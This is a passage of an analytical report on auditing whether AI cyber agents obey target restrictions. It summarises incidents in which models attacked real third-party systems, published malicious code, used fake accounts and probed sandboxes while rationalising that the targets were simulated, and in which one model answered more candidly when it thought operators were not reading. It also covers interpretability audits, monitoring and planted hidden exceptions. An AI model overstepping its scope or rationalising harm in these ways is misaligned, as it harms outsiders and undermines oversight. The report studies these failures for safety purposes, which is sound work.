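This gap probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each output was real, whereas the model in the run was not prompted to check. The copies also hadn't seen the earlier context, including the false statement about internet access, which gave the original model some reason to doubt what it saw.

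The follow-up questions provide better evidence, because the model had read the false statement before any of them. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. By then the model had seen more evidence that the internet was real, so what it had seen can't explain the decline.

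The software twice replaced older parts of the history with a summary. Acknowledgements of possible harm fell to almost zero after the first replacement, then rose to about 40% after the second. An auditor who asked the same question at two points in the task could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model recognised the danger.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. When it acknowledged possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it then claimed that everything was certainly simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or limited what it was doing.

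To obey a target restriction, a model has to recognise a third party's machine hundreds of actions into a task, when it is already committed to a plan. An auditor training a probe for whether a machine is a permitted target should therefore also collect activations from that late in a task.

### Did recognition control what Mythos 5 did?

The researchers resampled Mythos 5 at action 58, when it was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the malicious package. They added technical details, such as certificate information, that made the internet look more real or more simulated.

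At action 67, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of continuations with evidence of a real internet, and in about 11% without it. It continued to act outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of continuations with or without the evidence. At action 58, it did so in about 74% to 89% of continuations, depending on the condition. In one continuation, the model considered that what it was seeing might be real and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

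When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued with its original way of uploading the package. But in 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

How these results fit the five conditions depends on what counts as recognition. If saying that a target may be real counts as recognition, Mythos 5 often recognised the danger and acted anyway, so control failed. If recognition requires certainty, recognition usually failed, and control mostly worked in the rare cases where the model was certain. Either way, the model was prepared to attack unless it was sure it shouldn't, whereas an authorization checker would hold back until it had found permission.

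### How long did a reminder last?

In another experiment, the researchers inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not interact with any others. They varied the number of model turns between this message and the next action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Continuations in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
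| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model stopped in 90% of cases when the scope rule had just been given, so it could evidently apply the rule to its situation. Three turns later, the rule was still in the context, but the model followed it less than half as often. In Gamage's experiments with formatting rules, a comparable decline took 11 turns.

The intervening turns showed the model continuing its activity, so it read a history in which it seemed to have already disregarded the reminder. In a live run, the reminder would usually have stopped the model before such a history built up. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well a scope rule given at the start of a task would hold. It is better evidence about agents that have already started to overstep, and an audit of persistence should include them as well as agents that have behaved well for a long time. Anthropic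 calls the pattern a "momentum effect" and found it in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

### Opus 4.7 and the matching name

Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the company with the similar name. It noted that the website was real but assumed it was in scope, because the name matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network. The name matcher makes almost the same mistake with the hospital's relay-7. When the researchers asked, the model said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorization.

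They then resampled the transcript with three different additions: a domain registration record showing that the company had existed for years, a banner on the company's system forbidding access, and a note from the operator forbidding it more forcefully.

| Addition | Any action against the company | Reading only | Changing data, bypassing logins or scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 48% | 21% |
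| Registration record | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| Banner on the company's system | 23% | 21% | 2% |
| Operator's note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Information about authorization made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, as one would expect if Opus 4.7 already believed it was. The matching name was present in every condition, so the model wasn't acting on the name alone, and its recognition of authorization had at least some effect on its actions.

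But the banner and the note contained an order to keep out as well as a change in the target's status, and the model may only have been obeying the order. The registration record contained no such order, although an agent that checks authorization could have asked why a long-established business would be part of a fictional exercise. An agent that treats a matching name as permission until someone forbids the attack would produce the same results. A test could distinguish these two kinds of agent by providing a list of authorized systems that omits the company, without any message telling the agent to stay away.

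The percentages fit 48 continuations per condition. If that was the number, finding no violations would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6%.

The model could work out that it lacked authorization. When the researchers challenged its claim to be authorized by asking who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged in every sample that its actions were not permitted. During replays of key moments, however, it questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of cases. Its main failure was therefore that it did not recognize the target's status, because it seldom considered the question.

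### The model that stopped

The internal research model seemed to behave best. It tested at length whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It then recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. The July report cautiously took this as a sign that newer models might respond better.

Resampling undermined that interpretation. When the researchers restarted the model at the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of continuations. It had probably stopped by luck in the original run. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would need about 120 actions for an even chance of stopping. If the chances were closely linked across stretches, it might never stop in most runs. Anthropic doesn't know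 which is closer to the truth.

The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. When the opening stated that the situation was real, the model backed off in every continuation. It backed off in 14% of continuations with a neutral opening, and in none when the opening stated that the internet was simulated. In this model, a written conclusion that the target was real was enough to stop the attack, but the model rarely reached that conclusion by itself. When the researchers replayed the part where it had weighed the evidence, it decided in 75% of cases that the internet was a simulation.

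Restraint also depended on whether the model could give up. In a further experiment, the instructions allowed it to end a task that had become impossible, without penalty. In every continuation that started from the point where it discovered its own target was gone, the model gave up within four turns. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up in its actual run, once at first and seven more times later, but the command didn't work because of a configuration error. An auditor who tests an agent only with a working command for giving up could therefore overestimate its restraint when that command fails.

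### What did the activations add?

The experiments on Mythos 5 do not establish whether it believed what it wrote about the simulation. This matters because a model that failed to recognise real systems may need better evidence that they are real, but such evidence won't fix a model that knew and attacked anyway. Researchers can use white-box tools to investigate what the model believed without relying on its own account.

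Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text showed no doubt that it was simulated. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the NLA described the page as real.

The T-lens results were consistent with this. The model used no hedges in sentences that called the environment simulated, but its activations there resembled those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

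The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. They ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted rationalization as stable if at least three runs described it at ten or more tokens. Of the answers, 103 (4%) met this standard. One description was "building a justification for continuing".

That phrase has a benign reading. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued its task afterwards, so the NLA may just have summarised the text without detecting any hidden motive.

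The other two results have similar problems. The T-lens signal was only about 1.4 times as common as in the control, so most of the positions it picked out would probably have occurred anyway. Anthropic gives no equivalent of the 19% figure for exercises where the internet really was simulated. If the NLA also described simulated systems as real at 15% of actions there, the 19% figure would mean little. Even a correct description, like a successful probe, wouldn't show that Mythos 5 used the information when it chose its actions.

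The research model provided a better comparison. In 225 of 300 answers, it said that it wouldn't proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. It still continued with its task in 210 of those answers, usually on the grounds that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable rationalization signal in 10 of the 210, and no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and chose to stop.

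One would expect that contrast if the tool detects rationalization, but the numbers are small. The assessment doesn't include the number of answers in the second group. If that group was the remaining 15 of the 225, a signal rate of 10 in 210 would produce no signals in that group about 48% of the time.

Anthropic regards the Mythos 5 results as inconclusive on their own, but thinks they weakly suggest that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. The model's answers to follow-up questions lend this some support, since Mythos 5 contradicted itself and admitted more when it thought its operators weren't reading.

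### Why edited transcripts were more informative

Resampling directly measured attacks, the behaviour that matters for a restriction. When the operator's note reduced action against the company from 69% to 0%, the researchers knew exactly what they had changed. Comparing the two conditions also cancels out some grading errors, since a grader that flags too many actions will do so in both. With the NLA, by contrast, the researchers had to decide whether a description was accurate, whether it concerned the model's beliefs or just its text, and whether the model used the information.

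Despite this, the researchers say they trust stated reasoning and follow-up answers most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. They are less certain about resampling and interpretability, whose results are sensitive to details of the setup. This ranking is debatable for a target restriction, because stated reasoning also led to the wrong conclusion in the July report.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to white-box methods. The researchers used the NLA and the T-lens to read activations, but they report no experiment in which they changed activations and counted attacks. For example, they could have looked for a direction that separates real from simulated systems, pushed Mythos 5's activations along it at action 67, and compared the attack rate with the rate for random directions. Such an experiment might show whether the model would have stopped if it had internally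 recognized more strongly that the system was real, which the NLA descriptions can't show. The weak results are therefore evidence about using these two tools to read activations, and much less about interventions.

Edited transcripts show which changes to the text alter a model's action, but they may not reveal its internal reasons, because two models with different reasons could react to every edit in the same way.

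### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare Mythos 5 with later models. In the main scenario, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lies outside the stated scope. This scenario is closer to a test of an explicit restriction than the original incidents were. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

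Over 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did better than Mythos 5, but not better than every older model. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, had a rate of 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest at 12%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

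The main confound is that the environment was simulated, and in every harmful run the model treated something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

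A harmful run could therefore come from a model that would attack real people after rationalizing that they were fake, or from one that would behave well in a real setting. The targets were out of scope either way, as in AISI's simulated test, but the results can't show how the newer models would treat a real company.

In other scenarios, the model could complete a coding task only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The assessment's text calls Mythos 5 the worst model in these tests, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

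The company also looked for a cause in training. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it in two ways, one of which included more exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries. In some of these exercises, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting that. On a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more biased reasoning, the version with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is good evidence that training can reduce the fault, but it doesn't show where the fault came from or what changed inside the model, and the researchers found no single root cause.

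Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe. None of them included a cyber exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The company has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

### Later investigations

In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) extended the investigation to the July runs in which Mythos 5 targeted an open-source project during AISI's tests. AISI (2026) published its own analysis on the same day. According to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026), Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

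The new replays suggest that information about real people had more effect before the attack began than after. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript. When the researchers edited its internal notes beforehand to warn that real people could be harmed, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, or 5% when it received explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

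So a warning before the attack influenced the model much more than evidence during it. This fits the momentum effect, though the two edits also differed in content, and a warning in the model's own notes may influence it more than outside evidence. The momentum effect may also help explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking even when Järviniemi and colleagues added 16 facts about the maintainer just before the model submitted its malicious code.

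Three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise when they are being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

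Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four original incidents. METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement, announced on 9 September, initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. As of late October 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents.

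## How much should an interpretability audit raise confidence in a restriction?

Suppose the defensive agent has passed its behavioural tests, and an auditor then reports that the authorization record determines whether it attacks. How much more confident the network's owner should be that the agent has the restriction depends on how often an agent without it would get the same two results.

### Tests and audits as two pieces of evidence

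We assume for now that the agent is either the authorization checker, which has the restriction, or the name matcher, which relies on a proxy. By Bayes' theorem, each result multiplies the odds that the restriction is real by a likelihood ratio, which is the result's probability if the restriction is real divided by its probability if the agent uses a proxy.

The numbers in this example are invented. The owner starts out 70% confident that the restriction is real, which is odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. An agent with the restriction passes the behavioural tests with probability 0.98, and a name matcher passes them with probability 0.90. A pass therefore raises the odds to

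2.33 × 0.98 / 0.90 = 2.54,

which is a probability of 2.54 / 3.54, or about 72%.

The audit is positive with probability 0.8 if the restriction is real and 0.3 if the agent uses a proxy. A positive result raises the odds to

2.54 × 0.8 / 0.3 = 6.78,

or about 87%. The audit wrongly fails a fifth of the agents that have the restriction, while the tests fail only one in 50. It still moves the owner's confidence much further, because it catches 70% of name matchers and the tests catch only 10%.

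The table shows how the same 72% would change under other conditions.

| Result of the audit | Probability if the restriction is real | Probability if the agent uses a proxy | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 87% |
| Negative | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 42% |
| Positive, but the auditor tuned the method on the test cases | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 75% |
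| At least one positive in three independent audits | 0.992 | 0.657 | 1.51 | 79% |

The third row matters most in practice. Suppose the auditor used the behavioural test cases to train a probe and choose where to patch, and name and authorization agreed in nearly all of those cases. A name matcher that passes the tests will then often pass the audit for the same reason. A positive result is therefore weaker evidence, even though more agents of both kinds get one.

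The last row covers selective reporting. If a developer commissions three audits and publishes only a positive one, a name matcher has about a 66% chance of getting at least one positive result.

The result also depends on the owner's starting confidence. With the original tests and audit, someone who began at 50% would end at 74%, and someone who began at 90% would end at 96%. People who disagree about the 70% starting point can still agree on the likelihood ratios, so an auditor should report those.

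If the owner also considers the exception agent, the starting probabilities might be 65% for the restriction, 30% for the proxy and 5% for a hidden exception. Unless its rare date comes up, the exception agent passes the tests and the audit as often as the authorization checker does. After both positive results, the probabilities are 81% for the restriction, 13% for the proxy and 6% for a hidden exception. The probability of a hidden exception rises slightly because the evidence counts only against the proxy.

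### How low do the error rates have to be?

Raising confidence in the restriction from 72% to 99% would take a likelihood ratio of about 39. If the audit still passes 80% of agents with the restriction, it can pass at most about 2% of agents without the restriction to reach that ratio. By the rule of three, showing this would take a test on about 150 agents without the restriction, and the audit would have to fail all of them.

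Smaller samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If an audit wrongly passed six out of 20 such models, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from about 12% to 54%. The owner's confidence after a positive result could then reasonably range from 79% to 94%. With 30 wrong passes out of 100, that range would narrow to 84% to 91%.

These numbers have to come from running the whole audit, including the auditor's judgement, on models known to lack the restriction.

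### A benchmark for restriction audits

No published benchmark appears to measure these error rates for target restrictions. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the sandbagging game had only five models. The design proposed below combines parts of both with the two-by-two cases for testing probes.

The organisers would fine-tune many copies of one open-weight model to act as the defensive agent. For the first group, the training data would vary name and authorization independently, and only authorization would determine the right action. For the second group, the matching name would determine the right action. The third group would get the first group's data plus examples of attacks under one rare condition. All groups would have the same tools and amount of training, and the organisers would keep only models that pass a shared set of behavioural tests, so that auditors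 could not tell the groups apart by skill or test scores.

The organisers can be certain that a model in the second or third group lacks the restriction, because they can make it attack a prohibited machine. They can't be as certain that a model in the first group has it, because training on the right examples may still produce a proxy that nobody thought of, and even thousands of secret conflict cases could miss an accidental exception. But the more important number is how often the audit passes a model that lacks the restriction, and that depends only on the second and third groups, whose labels are certain.

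Auditors would not know how many models of each kind they had. For each model, they would give a probability p that the restriction is real, and the organisers would score it with a rule such as (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a real restriction and 0 otherwise. Over many models, auditors would get the best (lowest) score by reporting what they believe, which wasn't true in the sandbagging game. As in that game, some models should also have harmless odd habits, but here every group should include such models.

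To measure what interpretability adds, the organisers would randomly give some auditors white-box access and others only behavioural tools, with equal time and computing power. Both groups could run conflict cases. If the behavioural auditors reached a likelihood ratio of 8 and the white-box auditors reached 10, most of the evidence would come from the conflict cases.

The organisers should also report results for name matchers and exception agents separately. An audit that catches 90% of name matchers and no exception agents would have an average error rate of 55% on an even mixture, but its error rates for the two groups would be 10% and 100%.

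Copies of one model may still share features that make them all easy or all hard to audit, so 150 copies could provide much less evidence than 150 independent cases. The organisers should use several base models and keep some back until the auditors have finalised their methods. The flaws would also be planted, and a proxy that a model picks up during ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than a planted one.

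### How far should anyone rely on interpretability?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for relying on interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He compares looking for deceit through behaviour alone with asking people whether they are terrorists. You might learn something from how they answer, but you couldn't rely on it. His long-term aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive and ways to trick a model into misbehaving. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again.

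Amodei expected interpretability to become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose models within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Suppose "most" means that an audit catches 80% of agents without the restriction and passes 80% of those with it. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the confidence of the owner in the example to 91%. This would be an improvement, though the 20% that the audit fails to catch could include all the exception agents.

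Amodei also acknowledges in the essay that interpretability research was far from complete. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should make companies do. He preferred to require them to disclose how they use interpretability before a release.

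Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had once held the view he was criticising, replied within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws but argues that interpretability has equally serious ones. Models store many concepts in overlapping form, and the tools for separating them introduce errors. He also thinks it implausible in general that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. A target restriction is a property of this kind, so his argument applies to it.

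Proving that something is absent is especially hard. Nanda asks how much of a model researchers would have to understand to be sure they hadn't missed a deceptive circuit, and whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9%, they could run only that part and leave out the rest. Another answered that existing explanations capture at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address.

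Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. Raising confidence in the restriction from the owner's 72% to that figure would take a likelihood ratio of about 390. He would be shocked if probes gave even 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models, though he thinks it might be possible in a well-studied domain with reliable labels. Reliable labels are easier to get for a target restriction than for deception, because the owner's record provides them. But the hospital's relay-7 is dangerous because it is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar inputs are where he doubts that probes could give such confidence.

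He still wants interpretability as one layer among several, because it can provide evidence with different errors from those of behavioural tests. In the worked example, that difference means confidence ends at 87% rather than 75%. However, he would give priority to some behavioural methods, such as monitoring a model's chain of thought.

By December 2025, Nanda's team had changed direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for work that researchers can check on today's models through measurable tasks tied to a safety goal. One of his examples is Anthropic's steering of evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where a simple method did better than complex ones. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes, a "really boring technique" that works. Wiblin writes in his introduction to the interview that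 Nanda considers the most ambitious version of interpretability "probably dead".

Amodei's public emphasis has also shifted. By September 2026 he was calling for slower AI development and for independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report. This fits his earlier essay, which described a race between interpretability and the models' growing intelligence. Both measures would help even if interpretability didn't advance quickly enough.

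Other critics doubt that new white-box methods are worth the effort. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older essay, argues that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. AuditBench later gave this view some support. On average, white-box tools didn't help against its stronger concealment training, even though that training didn't directly target the models' activations.

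But white-box methods include far more than the five tools in AuditBench, and a better one may exist. The critics' argument is strongest for the name matcher, because giving a bystander's machine the attacker's name takes less work than any probe and tests the behaviour directly. It is weaker for the test-aware agent, which may recognise the test however the text is changed, and for exceptions whose trigger the tester can't guess. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore run the conflict cases first and use white-box methods for what those cases can't test.

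### Have white-box findings changed any decisions?

An audit changes the owner's decision only if it moves confidence past the point where deployment becomes worthwhile. Let B be the benefit of deploying an agent that has the restriction and L the expected loss from deploying one that lacks it. Deployment is worthwhile if the owner's confidence p satisfies

p × B > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (B + L).

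If L is four times B, the threshold is 80%, so only the independent audit, not the one tuned on the test cases, would justify deployment. If L is 20 times B, the threshold is about 95%, and even the 87% is too low.

In their 2026 system cards, developers use white-box findings mainly to interpret behavioural results. Examples are the steering experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 and the signs that Claude Mythos 5 internally represented some of its destructive actions as transgressive. No developer appears to have announced that a white-box finding stopped or delayed a release.

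OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations hadn't covered. OpenAI then wrote new evaluations based on those failures, added monitoring of whole task histories and restored limited access.

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra also followed poor results in alignment tests. Besides the regression in staying within scope, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI didn't need to know the mechanism behind these results to conclude that the model wasn't ready.

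Bad behaviour is also easier to act on because it is more likely to convince other people. A researcher who replied to Nanda's essay doubted that non-behavioural evidence would persuade others that a model is deceptive. The owner can watch a recording of an attack, but an activation pattern means little to anyone who doesn't already trust the method. Measured error rates would help to make such evidence more convincing.

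Newer safety cases also favour behavioural evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers have borrowed the idea from other safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

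The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says the guidelines deal with alignment training, containment and monitoring, and mentions no interpretability audit. The guidelines also exclude deployment, where the defensive agent's restriction would matter most. White-box evidence could still help with one guideline, which says developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block progress. A well-validated probe might catch recognition that the model doesn't write down.

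Another guideline bars automated graders from reading a model's chain of thought during training, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its reasoning. Auditors' probes should also be kept out of training. If a developer trains a model until the probe gives the desired reading, the reading may change while the attacks continue.

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. During research the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. It judges monitoring by how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both of which are outputs.

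Later that month, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities until safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would again depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

### What would outside auditors need?

The access an auditor needs depends on which explanation of the agent's good behaviour the audit has to rule out.

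| Access | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The agent with its tools, instructions and surrounding software | Run conflict cases, and edit and resample long transcripts |
| Activations on inputs the auditor chooses | Test probes for target status, including late in a task |
| The ability to change activations | Test whether recognition controls attacks, and suppress recognition of a test |
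| The ability to fine-tune a copy | Look for hacking skill that the model hides |
| Training data and an earlier version of the model | Look for planted exceptions and find what the restriction training changed |

Transcripts and interviews with employees, which Anthropic has agreed to give METR, are enough to reconstruct an incident but not to test whether recognition controls attacks. To allow that test without handing over the weights, the developer could run the auditor's code on its own machines and return the activations and results. The auditor would then need to confirm that the audited model is the one the owner will deploy, for example by having an independent party compare cryptographic fingerprints of the weights on both systems.

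GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* treats pre-deployment evaluations as a basis for deciding on release conditions and safeguards. Assessors could also work inside the company. Another GovAI paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), argues that embedded assessors can more deeply and flexibly examine risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. For a target restriction, they could read the training data and check whether the developer had already seen the audit's conflict cases.

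In September 2026, InfoCom reported that there was still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation. OpenAI had proposed international technical standards but didn't intend them as compulsory checks before release. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. That body could require auditors to publish how often they wrongly find a property in models that lack it.

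Auditors also have to repeat their work when the model changes. Nanda expects an update to break interpretability tools only if it uses a sizeable share of the original training compute, and thinks developers could afford to refit the tools then. But refitting a probe doesn't show that the restriction survived the update, and a small amount of training might remove the restriction while the probe still works.

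Finally, an auditor needs the right to publish a negative result. If the developer can keep failed audits secret, the owner can't tell whether a positive report came from the only audit or from the most favourable of several.
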